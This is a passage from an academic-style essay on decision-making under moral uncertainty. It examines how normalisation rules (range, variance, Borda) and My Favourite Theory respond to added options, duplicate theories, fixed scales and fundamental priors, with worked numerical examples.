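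B overtakes A because B′, a slightly worse version of B, is available. B′ ranks below B on both theories, so B gains 1 point. B′ ranks below A on one theory and above A on the other, so A gains only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The gap between B and B′ is tiny, but its size doesn't affect the scores.

An exact duplicate of B would leave A in the lead here, but exact duplicates can change the result in other cases. MacAskill and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Graham Oddie, in which a runaway train is about to hit five workers. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. Her remaining credence is split equally between two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One ranks flicking the switch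 above pushing, and the other ranks them equally. Flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.4. If she can flick the switch either left or right, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

### Redundant alternatives

The range rule's indifference to duplicates follows from one of the axioms Dhillon and Mertens use to characterise it. This axiom, independence of redundant alternatives, requires that adding lotteries over existing options, including exact duplicates, not affect the ranking of the rest. They depart from Arrow mainly by allowing the strength of people's preferences to affect the social ranking.

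Suppose we calculate a theory's scale from its own values, and adding lotteries over existing options never changes it. If the best option is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, a lottery between them can have any value in between. By this theory's values, every list with the same best and worst values is therefore equivalent to those two options plus some lotteries. All such lists must have the same scale, so the scale can depend only on the range, which is the gap between the best and worst values.

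This is a stronger requirement than indifference to duplicates. Someone could agree that the number of pens shouldn't matter but still think a theory's scale should depend on how its values are distributed between the extremes. The theorem is also about people, each of whom counts equally. To apply it to moral theories, we have to treat a theory with credence 0.6 like 60 people with identical preferences in a population of 100.

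### The cost of using only the extremes

Ignoring everything between the extremes can give far too much influence to a theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Sophie, who has 1% credence in absolutism and 99% in bounded utilitarianism. When the range covers every option she might face, her 1% credence in absolutism is enough to forbid her from lying to the murderer.

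Suppose Sophie's family consists of four people, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The range on utilitarianism is then 20 billion lives. Lying gains 0.99 × 4/20,000,000,000, or about 0.0000000002, from utilitarianism and loses 0.01 from absolutism. The loss is about 50 million times the gain, so it would be very odd to describe the two theories as having equal say.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that variance normalisation treats utilitarianism and absolutism more fairly. Most options affect few people, so utilitarian values cluster in the middle, with a few extreme outliers. Absolutist values are all at the top or the bottom, so equalising the variance reduces absolutism's influence.

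But this doesn't guarantee that Sophie may lie. Even if absolutism forbids exactly half of the options, which is the assumption most favourable to lying, lying and not lying are two standard deviations apart on absolutism. Lying comes out ahead only if 0.99 × 4/s is greater than 0.01 × 2, where s is the standard deviation of the utilitarian values, so s must be less than 198 lives. Options that affect ten billion lives add so much to the variance that they would have to make up fewer than about four in every 10¹⁶ options for s to stay that low. Whether the variance rule avoids the absurd result therefore depends on how heavily catastrophes count among the possible options.

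### Dividing weight among versions

MacAskill and colleagues respond to the problem of duplicates by giving each option a weight, with the weights adding up to one. When an option divides into several versions, they share its weight. Mathematicians call such an assignment of weights a measure. For variance normalisation, write w(X) for the weight of option X. The spread of theory Tᵢ is then

sᵢ(R) = √[ Σ w(X) × (CWᵢ(X) − mᵢ)² ], where mᵢ = Σ w(X) × CWᵢ(X).

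In the reference for a friend, suppose telling the truth, declining and lying each have a weight of 1/3. If the agent lists two colours of ink, each lie gets 1/6, and with three colours each gets 1/9. The standard deviations stay at 4.11 and 4.08, and she should tell the truth however many pens she owns. The weight doesn't have to be divided equally. (MacAskill and colleagues don't see how to solve the corresponding problem about copies of theories in this way.)

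Under the weighted Borda rule, an option's score is the total weight below it minus the total weight above it. This restores the original winner when the switch goes both left and right, but it doesn't solve the problem of B′. If A has a weight of 1/2 and B and B′ each have 1/4, B still beats A by 0.15 to 0.10. The variance rule works better with near-copies, because a small difference in value has only a small effect on the variance but counts as a full step in a ranking.

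Dividing weights also doesn't solve the problem about the charity's letter. A policy of giving only if the ink is blue isn't a version of any of the original four policies, so it has no existing weight to share. The agent could give it a weight of zero because she knows the colour of the ink is irrelevant. But to do this in general, she would have to identify every irrelevant feature of the world before calculating the scale.

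Leicht wants to apply the same repair to the fixed-sum rule, so that each of two lies with half the usual weight counts half as much towards the fixed sum. The preprint's formula doesn't achieve this, because it divides each option's share by its weight. If a theory values lying today, lying tomorrow and not lying equally, and their weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, each lie receives twice the score of not lying. Dividing every value by the weighted sum of the values would produce the intended result.

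A harder question is when two entries on a list count as versions of one option. Leicht thinks that lying today and lying tomorrow should share one weight, but that saving someone from torture now and saving them in two years should each get a full weight. The delay obviously matters in the torture case. But when a difference matters on one theory and not on another, the agent needs a further reason to count the entries as one option or two, and the choice may favour one of the theories.

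Gustafsson objects that the repair works only when several versions of an option replace it on the list, not when a duplicate is added. Suppose the agent has had both pens all along. The weight of lying already covers both colours, so listing them separately makes no difference. Now suppose she had only a black pen, and someone hands her a blue one. Lying in blue ink is a new option with its own weight, so lying now takes up a larger share of the total. If all the options have equal weights, telling the truth and declining to answer are now tied. If someone also hands her a green pen, she should decline to answer. Gustafsson thinks that adding duplicates shouldn't affect what a morally conscientious person does. He also endorses Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure is ad hoc, with no justification apart from the problem it is meant to solve.

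A defender of the measure could insist that lying with the new pen should share the existing weight of lying. But the weight of lying in black ink would then depend on which other pens the agent owned. The agent would have to revise the weights whenever she gained an option, and she would first need a test for recognising duplicates.

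## Does fixing the scale over a wider set of options solve the problem?

In all the reversals so far, the agent computed the scale from the options in front of her, so adding or removing options could change how much each theory counted. This is narrow normalisation, and Lockhart's original rule is an example. Broad normalisation keeps the same scale in every decision.

Suppose an agent has already fixed s₁ and s₂ when she notices that she could reveal her friend's secret. The new option gets a score, but the scores of keeping and breaking the promise stay the same because the new option doesn't enter their formula. This stability is the main attraction of the broad approach here, but its defenders also have two arguments unrelated to manipulation.

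### Circular verdicts

Narrow normalisation can recommend B over A, C over B, and A over C. Sepielli raised this objection to Lockhart's rule, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that it applies to every narrow statistical method.

The proof relies on decisions between two options. If a theory values them at x and y, its range is the gap between x and y, and its standard deviation is half the gap. Any other measure of spread is also a fixed multiple of the gap. Dividing the gap by the spread therefore gives the same number for every theory, which is 1 under the range rule and 2 under the variance rule. A theory on which the two options differ greatly in value has the same influence as a theory on which they barely differ, so the option with more total credence behind it wins.

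Now suppose the agent has a credence of one third in each of three theories.

| Option | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

- Between A and B, T₁ and T₃ favour B, so B wins by 2/3 to 1/3.
- Between B and C, T₁ and T₂ favour C, so C wins.
- Between C and A, T₂ and T₃ favour A, so A wins.

Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities of voters prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. It arises here because the narrow method discards the sizes of the gaps. T₂ favours A over B by 2, while the other two theories each favour B by 1. If the units in the table were fixed, A and B would tie, and so would the other two pairs.

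The published proof uses credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the narrow verdicts still form a cycle. With the units in the table fixed, A scores 0.9, B scores 1.0 and C scores 1.1, so C is best and A is worst. A fixed scale can't produce a cycle as long as each theory gives an option the same value in every decision, because each option then has a single score and the options can be ranked by those scores.

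MacAskill and colleagues describe a case with the same structure. Jason, a sales manager, must hire one of three applicants. He has credence 0.3 in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C; 0.3 in a non-consequentialist theory that ranks them B, C, A; and 0.4 in a consequentialist theory that ranks them C, A, B. Under the narrow Borda rule, C gets the job. If A withdraws, B gets it instead, by 0.6 to 0.4, even though A would not have been hired.

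The traditional objection to cycles is that they make people exploitable. An agent who starts with A will pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for C, and a little more to swap C for A, which leaves her with A and less money. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such arguments succeed, citing Arif Ahmed's work on how agents with cyclical preferences can avoid the losses. Gustafsson replies that a very modest use of backward induction (reasoning from the last choice to the first) defeats Ahmed's defence. *Statistical normalization methods* counts the cycles against narrow methods but doesn't treat them as decisive.

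### Decisions with different stakes

The same article gives more weight to a second argument, that a decision can matter a great deal on one theory and very little on another. Whether to tell a lie might be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. Narrow methods can't represent this difference because they rescale every decision to the same size.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.45 in T₁, which forbids lying, and 0.55 in T₂, on which only consequences matter. In one choice, she could lie to spare a colleague a moment's embarrassment, which is better by 1 on T₂. In another, she could lie to get a stranger out of danger, which is better by 50 on T₂. Each lie is worse by 10 on T₁. Under any narrow method, she should tell both lies, because T₂ has more credence. If she fixes both spreads at 20, she should be honest with her colleague, since 0.45 × 10/20 (about 0.23) is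 greater than 0.55 × 1/20 (about 0.03). She should still lie for the stranger, since 0.55 × 50/20 is about 1.38.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that they propose normalisation only for theories with no true common scale, so there is no fact about which decisions have higher stakes on T₁ than on T₂. They give the same answer to another of Sepielli's objections, that narrow methods contradict themselves from one decision to the next. When the agent could only keep or break her promise, the gap between those two options was the same on both theories. Once she could also reveal the secret, the gap on T₁ was a tenth of the gap on T₂. These results would contradict each other if they described how the theories really compare, but MacAskill and colleagues don't claim that they do.

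The answer doesn't fully address the example of the two lies. On T₂, the second lie matters 50 times as much as the first. That ratio is meaningful even if the theories are incomparable, because it involves only one theory, but the narrow method ignores it.

The people who developed variance normalisation have taken both sides. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, tentatively preferred the broad version, partly because he thought it captured equal say better. *Statistical normalization methods*, which he wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, also prefers it. The book he published with Krister Bykvist and Ord in the same year as that article tentatively prefers the narrow version, for two main reasons. First, it offers a principled solution to infectious incomparability, in which some credence in a theory that can't rank certain options leaves the agent's overall ranking incomplete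 too. Second, people can use it. An agent can roughly list her present options, but she has little idea how they compare with every option she might ever have. The article accepts this difficulty but distinguishes a criterion, which determines what is correct, from a procedure that people can follow. A criterion can be right even if nobody can apply it exactly, but it must give a definite answer, and whether broad normalisation does so depends on the reference set.

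### All conceivable options

Sepielli considered scaling theories over every conceivable option, so that nobody could add to the set. But there seem to be infinitely many conceivable options, and Gustafsson points out that the Borda rule then fails. Most options have infinitely many options above them and infinitely many below, so their scores are infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

The range rule fails for theories with no best or worst option. On total utilitarianism, any world can be improved by adding another happy person, so the range is infinite. Taking ever larger finite sets doesn't help. If the best outcome in the set contains N happy lives, the range is at least N, and an act that benefits someone by 10 contributes at most 10/N to the score, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. A theory with bounded values would then determine every choice between options it ranks differently,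 even if the agent were 99% sure of total utilitarianism.

Variance normalisation can work for some unbounded theories if each option has a weight and the weights add up to one. Suppose a theory assigns options the values 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mean and variance are both 2, because the extreme options have very little weight. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as an advantage of the variance rule. But the variance is finite only if the weights fall fast enough. With the same weights, if the values started at 1.5 and each was 1.5 times the one before, the mean would be 3 but the variance would be infinite.

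Another problem remains even with finitely many options, because an option's value may depend on the alternatives to it. Giving £10 to a charity may be admirable if the alternative is to keep the money, but wrong if the agent could just as easily give it to a charity that would do ten times as much good with it. The donation then has no single value to enter in a list of conceivable options. *Statistical normalization methods* therefore averages over menus, the sets of options the agent might face together, and a theory can value the donation differently on each menu. The agent then needs a probability for each menu.

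### The options the agent expects to face

The obvious probabilities to use are the agent's current credences. If she thinks she will rarely have the chance to betray anyone, betrayals should count for little in her scale. The scale therefore changes as her expectations change.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every option she expects to face is like one of the three in the promise case. Options like A are worth 10 on T₁ and 0 on T₂, options like B are worth 0 and 10, and options like D are worth −90 and 5. Options like A and options like B have equal weight, and options like D have the rest. Her credences are still 0.6 in T₁ and 0.4 in T₂.

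| Weight of betrayals | s₁ | s₂ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.83 | 5.00 | 1.03 | 0.80 | A |
| 1% | 10.68 | 4.97 | 0.56 | 0.80 | B |

The verdict changes when the weight of betrayals passes about 0.35%. Suppose the agent takes a job handling confidential records, which raises the weight from 0.1% to 1%. She should now break her promise to visit her friend, although the job has nothing to do with the friend or the promise.

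If the aim is to describe how the theories really compare, this can't be right, because a new job doesn't change the importance of promises. *Statistical normalization methods* recognises that someone with a more modest aim might accept a moving scale. It warns that she would then face problems over time. The rule could tell her to choose an option although she knew that, once she had chosen it, she would wish she had chosen differently, because the choice itself would have moved the scale. (She could avoid this by scaling over the plans available at some fixed starting point, but she would then have to explain why that point was special.)

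Gustafsson objects that normalising with current credences amounts to normalising over the available options. An agent about to make a decision is certain which options she has. If her scale reflects only what she now expects to choose between, it depends on her current options, which broad normalisation was supposed to prevent.

### The fundamental prior

*Statistical normalization methods* instead proposes fixing the scale with the agent's fundamental prior, her distribution of credence before she takes any evidence into account. New evidence changes her current credences but not her fundamental prior, so the scale doesn't change. Taking the job with the confidential records no longer affects the promise.

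For a variance-based scale, let P(M) be the prior probability of facing menu M. The spread of theory Tᵢ is

sᵢ = √[ Σ P(M) × Varₘ(CWᵢ) ], summed over every menu M,

where Varₘ(CWᵢ) is the variance of Tᵢ's values over the options on M. The agent computes this once for each theory and divides by it in every decision. A broad range rule would use the expected range instead.

The proposal doesn't determine what the prior should be. Subjective Bayesians think people can rationally start from different priors, so for them the prior is just a psychological fact about the agent. Two people could then agree about the facts, the options and the probability of each moral theory, and still disagree about whether to keep the promise, because one gives betrayals a prior weight of 0.1% and the other gives them 1%. Objective Bayesians think a prior must meet certain standards, but they would need standards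 precise enough to distinguish between 0.1% and 1%.

Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a morally conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she had in the past. A defender could reply that a fundamental prior doesn't have to be something she once had in mind, but can summarise how she responds to evidence now. This weakens the complaint about the past, but it doesn't answer Pivato's objection in *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord* (2022) that the weights on options are ad hoc. An agent needs a prior to learn about the world, but it doesn't follow that her prior expectation of meeting chances to betray people has any bearing on how much a promise matters compared with helping a stranger.

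The best available motivation is equal say. If theories should have equal influence over decisions, we have to specify which decisions, and a probability distribution over menus is one way to do that. But this reasoning seems to support using current credences rather than the fundamental prior, since an agent who wants her theories to have equal influence over her life should presumably care about the decisions she is likely to face. The prior gives her a stable scale, but it equalises influence over an imaginary range of decisions that may be very different from the ones she faces.

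### Equal voting power

A theorem in *Statistical normalization methods* makes the link between equal influence and variance precise. It adapts voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election if every way the others might vote is equally likely. For a moral theory, the equivalent of a vote is a tiny amount of extra credence.

MacAskill had already argued that we should consider how much is at stake as well as the chance of being decisive. On utilitarianism, getting the right answer matters much more when the question is about saving a million people than when it is about pricking someone with a pin. The theorem therefore measures a theory's power by how much the agent's decisions can be expected to improve, as that theory values them, when its credence increases by a tiny amount.

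Suppose a theory favours A over B by a normalised gap of d, and the agent adds a small amount p to her credence in it. This raises A relative to B by about p × d, so the order changes only if B was ahead by less than that. If we know nothing about how the rest of her credence is distributed, the chance of such a narrow lead is proportional to p × d. A change in the order is an improvement of d according to the theory, so the expected improvement is proportional to p × d².

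The theorem adds this up over every pair of options, with each pair weighted by the chance that both are on the menu. Let q(X) be the prior probability that option X appears. For theories that give an option the same value on every menu, the total is proportional to

Vᵢ = Σ q(X) × q(Y) × (CWᵢ(X) − CWᵢ(Y))², summed over every pair of options X and Y.

Apart from a factor that is the same for every theory, Vᵢ is the weighted variance, with each option's weight proportional to its chance of appearing. Under the theorem's assumptions, equalising the expected improvement across theories requires equalising Vᵢ. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, not the size of the improvement, the square disappears and the result is the mean-difference rule.

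Measuring the improvement is circular, because it needs a unit and the units are what we are trying to choose. The theorem deals with this by requiring the agent to measure the improvement on the same normalised scale that she uses to make decisions. Variance is the only statistic that meets this requirement.

### Menus that someone has designed

The formula for Vᵢ multiplies the chance that X appears by the chance that Y appears. That gives the chance of their appearing together only if one option's presence on a menu is independent of which others are there. *Statistical normalization methods* states this openly as an assumption. (Its proof also treats the number of options on a menu as unrelated to which options they are, which doesn't strictly follow from independence.)

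Ordinary menus violate the assumption. For example, someone who can accept a job can also decline it, and someone who can lie can usually tell the truth. Whoever designs the menus can also violate the assumption deliberately.

Suppose an employee could work on hospital equipment or on advertising. For either project, she could buy parts from her employer's subsidiary or slightly better parts from an outside supplier. She has credence 0.1 in T₁, on which only loyalty to the employer matters, and 0.9 in T₂, on which she should do as much good as possible.

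| Option | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital equipment, subsidiary | 10 | 10 |
| Hospital equipment, outside supplier | 0 | 11 |
| Advertising, subsidiary | 10 | 0 |
| Advertising, outside supplier | 0 | 1 |

If each option is equally likely to appear, the standard deviations are 5 for T₁ and about 5.02 for T₂, so the theories are on almost the same scale. But the employer always chooses the project and leaves her to choose the supplier. On every menu she sees, buying from the subsidiary is better by 10 on T₁ and worse by 1 on T₂. Weighted by her credences, the subsidiary gains 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.20 on T₁ and loses 0.9 × 1/5.02 ≈ 0.18 on T₂, so she always buys from it, as T₁ recommends, although she is 90% sure that T₁ is false.

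T₂ would strongly influence the choice between hospital equipment and advertising, but she never faces that choice. She sees each of the four options equally often. The employer has changed only which options appear together, and Vᵢ does not depend on that.

Averaging the variance within each menu does take account of it. If the two menus are equally likely, T₂'s spread is only 0.5, its side of the calculation rises to 1.8, and the outside supplier wins easily. But this result requires the probabilities in the scale to reflect what the employer does, and the fundamental prior doesn't change when the employee learns how the employer designs menus. If she uses her current credences instead, the employer can change the scale by designing different menus. She could have allowed for scheming employers in her prior from the start, but then options would not appear independently of one another in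 the prior, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Estimating the scale from a sample

With a fixed scale, adding options to today's menu can't reverse the order of two existing options, provided that the theories assign those two the same values as before. The consultant who wanted a committee to choose B can't get that result by adding a terrible proposal to the agenda, and the agent can't change the order by thinking of more alternatives.

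But no real agent can compute the scale exactly. MacAskill and colleagues note that an agent could approximate an option's broad score if she knew its percentile rank among all possible options, and they doubt that anyone could know even that. She could instead estimate each theory's spread from a sample of options. Even an honestly drawn sample can mislead her, because the variance may depend heavily on rare extremes.

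In the promise example, A should win under the variance rule if the correct weight for betrayals is 0.1%. With that weight, a random sample of 1,000 options will contain one betrayal on average. About one sample in 50 will contain four or more, which makes the agent's estimate of s₁ so high that B wins. The range rule does much worse, because its estimate depends on whether the sample contains any betrayals. About 37% of samples contain none, so A wins in those samples, although B is the correct winner under the range rule once betrayals count.

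Someone who supplies the sample can distort the result more than chance would. Suppose the agent asks an adviser for typical options and receives 500 like A, 500 like B and one betrayal. A wins under the variance rule. If the adviser adds three more betrayals, B wins by about 0.80 to 0.77. All four betrayals may be real options with accurate values, and four among more than a thousand would be hard to notice. To detect the manipulation, the agent would need to know already how common betrayals should be, but she was relying on the sample to tell her that.

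This makes the choice of sample more important than the choice of any one menu, because a biased sample distorts the scale that the agent then uses in every decision. Under narrow normalisation, the distortion from an added option is limited to the decision in which it appears.

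## Can splitting one theory into near-copies change its weight?

Fixing the scale protects the agent against additions to her menu, but the normalised score also depends on her list of theories. She might list utilitarianism as a single theory or as two versions, one that counts only human welfare and one that also counts animal welfare. Theory individuation is the rule for deciding whether two moral views count as one theory or two. Its effect on the verdict depends on where the new entry's weight comes from and how the aggregation rule uses that weight.

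### Equal weights for every listed theory

Suppose an agent has no idea which of her theories is more likely to be true, so she gives them equal weight. In the original choice about the promise, T₁ (loyalty) and T₂ (doing good) each get a weight of 1/2, and keeping the promise ties with breaking it.

She then reads a book that distinguishes two views about loyalty. On one, her friend has a right to what she promised, and on the other, betrayal corrupts her character. Both favour keeping the promise by the same amount. If she enters them separately, each of the three theories gets 1/3. Loyalty's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and keeping the promise wins. With n versions of loyalty on the list, its share is n/(n + 1). Anyone who can draw distinctions within T₂ can push the verdict the other way. (Parliaments and lotteries face the same question if they give each theory an equal number of seats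 or tickets.)

Probability theory rules this out for an agent who already has credences. If the two versions exclude each other and together cover everything she meant by loyalty, her credences in them must add up to her credence in loyalty. If that was 1/2, she could give each version 1/4, and the tie would remain.

But conserving credence doesn't correct a bias in the initial list. If the agent had read the book before assigning any weights, equal shares would have given loyalty 2/3, and later splits would have preserved that figure. She needs some reason for her initial credences other than the number of entries on the list.

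### Following the most credible theory

Splitting a theory can also change the verdict when the copies divide the original theory's credence between them. My Favourite Theory tells the agent to do what her most credible theory permits, so it matters whether a view's credence is in one theory or spread across several. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has credence 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids it. My Favourite Theory tells her to kill.

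Sophie then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of hedonistic utilitarianism and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both still require the killing, so she is as confident as before that it is right. But the non-consequentialist theory is now the one she finds most credible, so My Favourite Theory implies that she should refrain. An opponent of utilitarianism would therefore want to split it into more versions under My Favourite Theory, whereas an advocate would want to do so under equal weights.

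Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined form of the rule in 2014. If two theories tie for the highest credence, the agent follows the one she has violated less recently. Otherwise, someone evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. If the agent's favourite theory permits everything, she consults the next most credible one. Neither refinement helps Sophie, who has a clear favourite both before and after the split.

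To deal with splitting, they added a fine-grained principle for individuating theories. Two theories count as the same theory if and only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. Exact copies therefore merge, as do theories that differ only in situations she is certain she will never face.

However, the principle makes the list of theories depend on the options the agent expects to face. Suppose Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism differ only about a choice that she is certain will never arise. They count as one theory with a credence of 0.6, and she should kill. If someone convinces her that there is a one-in-a-billion chance of facing that choice, they become two theories with a credence of 0.3 each, and she should refrain, even though her current options and the theories' scales have not changed.

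### Ninety-eight versions of prioritarianism

MacAskill and Ord (2018) object in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that the fine-grained principle leaves any real person with very little credence in her favourite theory. Their example is Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight to give the worse off. She has a credence of 0.01 in each of 98 versions, which disagree in a few rare cases, and 0.02 in utilitarianism.

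Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, and a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. All 98 versions of prioritarianism require the equal distribution. Utilitarianism requires the larger total. Because utilitarianism is her single most credible theory, My Favourite Theory requires her to choose the larger total too, even though she is 98% sure that doing so is wrong.

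Gustafsson replies that this objection must rest on some principle, and he finds fault with each candidate. One is My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. Splitting a theory doesn't affect this rule, because it adds up the credence of all the theories that permit an option. But MacAskill and Ord themselves reject it because, like narrow normalisation, it can lead an agent to make cyclical choices.

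Another candidate is the intuition that the 98 versions belong together. Gustafsson argues that if they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. This is a fair reply to the charge that individuation must be arbitrary, but it gives up the fine-grained principle, and someone still has to specify the better grouping.

A critic could also make the weaker claim that a theory with minuscule credence should not decide the matter. Gustafsson answers that this leads to cycles too, just as supermajority voting has the same paradoxes as simple majority voting, only more rarely. A higher threshold makes cycles rarer because they need more steps. Any theory that ranks the options consistently must reject at least one step of a cycle. If every step has 98% of the agent's credence behind it, the theories that reject a given step have at most 2% between them,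 so the cycle must have at least 50 steps. The possibility of such a cycle is a weak reason for letting a theory with 2% credence overrule the other 98%.

Gustafsson's last reply is that a bias against prioritarianism may be justified, because the exact amount of extra weight for the worse off is arbitrary in each version, and arbitrariness counts against a moral theory. But Tracy's credences should already reflect this. If she has considered the arbitrariness and is still 98% confident that some version of prioritarianism is true, then penalising the versions again because each is individually improbable counts the same defect twice. MacAskill and Ord make a similar complaint about people who reject maximising expected choiceworthiness as too demanding. A theory's demandingness may be a reason to give it less credence, but not a further reason to reject the method of aggregation.

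Gustafsson no longer accepts My Favourite Theory, for a reason unrelated to individuation. Suppose an agent has equal credence in T₁ and T₂ and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.55. If it supports T₁, she will face the earlier choice between going up (worth 5 on T₁ and 1 on T₂) and going down (worth 4 on both). If it supports T₂, the values of going up will be swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up in either case. If T₁ is true, there is a 0.55 chance that the argument will support it, so this plan has an expected value of 3.2, and the same holds for T₂. Always going down is worth 4 on both theories, so she knows in advance that her plan has a lower expected value whichever theory is true.

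### Groups of comparable theories

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, offers a principled way to group theories. He thinks that what two theories claim sometimes gives us a common unit for comparing them. If one theory values only pleasure and another values both pleasure and knowledge, it is natural to assume that they agree about the value of pleasure. Theories comparable in this way form a comparability class. On the coarse-grained version of My Favourite Theory, the agent combines the theories within each class and follows the combined verdict of the most credible class.

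If the versions of prioritarianism form one class, Tracy should follow them. But MacAskill and colleagues ask us to suppose that none of her theories are comparable with each other. Each version is then its own class, and utilitarianism wins again. This supposition is plausible because calibrating utilitarianism and prioritarianism on 16-year-olds gave a different exchange rate from calibrating them on 64-year-olds, and two versions of prioritarianism that weight the worse off differently raise the same difficulty.

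Tarsney offers a way to compare theories that have nothing obvious in common. Someone unsure whether what matters is pleasure or preference satisfaction may also have some credence in a hybrid theory on which both matter. They can then use the hybrid's exchange rate between the two goods to compare the theories that value only one of them.

Under the coarse-grained rule, a hybrid could have far too much influence relative to its credence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.35 in hedonism, 0.25 in a theory about preferences and 0.40 in a Kantian theory, and can't compare any of them. The Kantian theory decides. If she moves 0.01 from hedonism to a hybrid that makes the first two comparable, they form a class with a total credence of 0.60, and that class decides instead. An opponent of Kantianism would therefore want to find a hybrid that the agent considers slightly credible.

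Tarsney sees limits to how far hybrids can connect theories. Some moral claims may contradict each other, as when a Kantian argument for autonomy assumes there is a self and a Buddhist teaching denies it. In other cases, the most plausible hybrid would leave two values incomparable or give one of them absolute priority. For example, contractarianism bases morality on what people could agree to, and a hybrid of it with Kantianism might always put Kantian duties first. An agent with 0.999 credence in contractarianism and 0.001 in Kantianism would then have to obey Kantianism whenever the two conflict. Tarsney accepts this result up to a point, and hopes that whatever solves the problem of tiny probabilities in decision theory will also limit it.

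### Near-copies in a normalised sum

A normalised sum uses all of the agent's credence, so exact copies have no effect. If she divides a theory into two copies with credences p and q, both have the same values and the same spread s. Together they contribute

p × CW(A)/s + q × CW(A)/s = (p + q) × CW(A)/s,

which is what the undivided theory contributed. Near-copies are different, because each may have its own spread.

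Suppose a trustee must decide how to spend a legacy. She can fund a clinic (A), restore a chapel as the donor wished (B), create a wetland (C) or drain one (D). She has credence 0.6 in theory F, on which she should promote welfare, and 0.4 in theory G, on which she should respect the donor's wishes. F has two equally likely versions, Fa and Fb, which use the same unit of value and agree about the clinic and the chapel. On Fa, the lives of wild animals are good on balance, so creating a wetland would be excellent and draining one would be terrible. Fb reverses those two values.

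| Option | Fa (credence 0.3) | Fb (credence 0.3) | G (credence 0.4) | Score if F is averaged first | Score if Fa and Fb are scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clinic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| B: chapel | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: create a wetland | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: drain a wetland | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the trustee averages the two versions before scaling, their views about the wetland cancel out. F's values become 2, 0, 0 and 0, with a range of 2, so the clinic's small advantage fills F's whole scale and A wins by 0.60 to 0.40. If she scales Fa and Fb separately, each has a range of 20, and the clinic's advantage fills only a tenth of each scale. A's score falls to 0.3 × 2/20 + 0.3 × 2/20 = 0.06, and the trustee should restore the chapel. Variance normalisation gives the same two verdicts, with A winning by 1.39 to 0.92 after averaging and losing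 by 0.17 to 0.92 after separate scaling.

Splitting F has weakened it on a question on which its versions agree, although its total credence is the same. The weaker result has something in its favour. But if the trustee became sure that Fa was the correct version of F, while keeping a total credence of 0.6 in F, B would win with 0.40 against 0.30 for C and 0.06 for A. B would also win if she settled on Fb. Under averaging, she would therefore fund the clinic even though she knows that resolving her doubt about wild animals either way would lead her to restore the chapel.

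Splitting can also strengthen a view. Suppose two versions again have credence 0.3 each and assign 10 to helping people, but the second also assigns 40 to helping hens. If the agent scales each version separately, over ranges of 10 and 40, they add 0.3 + 0.075 = 0.375 to the score for helping people. If the agent averages them first, the average has a range of 20 and adds 0.6 × 10/20 = 0.30.

### One scale for a family of theories

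Separate scaling has another fault. In the example of the hens, the two versions agree about the value of helping people, but after scaling, helping people counts for four times as much on one version as on the other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject separate scaling for theories that are comparable with each other. They also reject averaging first, because it can make an option win when the agent loses confidence in a theory that favours that option.

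In a version of their example, T₁ is not comparable with the other two theories, but T₂ and T₃ share a unit.

| Option | T₁ (credence 4/9) | T₂ (credence 2/9) | T₃ (credence 3/9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Averaging T₂ and T₃ by credence gives values of 8, 10 and 12. Scaling then stretches this narrow range to full size, so the pair supports C with its full combined credence of 5/9, and C beats A. Suppose the agent abandons T₂ and divides its credence between T₁ and T₃ in proportion to their own. T₁ then has 4/7 and T₃ has 3/7, so A beats C, even though the agent has given up a theory that ranks A best.

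The book tentatively proposes that each family of comparable theories should have a single scale. The agent combines the values that every theory in the family assigns to every option, then scales them together so that the variance of the combined list equals the variance of each theory outside the family. The theories in the family keep their common unit, and none of their disagreements cancel out before scaling. In the example, A wins both before and after the agent abandons T₂. For the trustee, the combined values of Fa and Fb have the same variance as either version alone, so she should restore the chapel.

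This method is vulnerable to new members of the family. Suppose the trustee can fund a clinic (A), restore a chapel (B) or improve the housing of hens (C). She has credence 0.6 in H, on which only human welfare matters and the options are worth 10, 0 and 0. She has credence 0.4 in G, on which the options are worth 0, 10 and 0. Under the range rule, A beats B by 0.60 to 0.40. She then moves 0.01 credence from H to H+, which agrees with H about people but values better housing for hens at 40.

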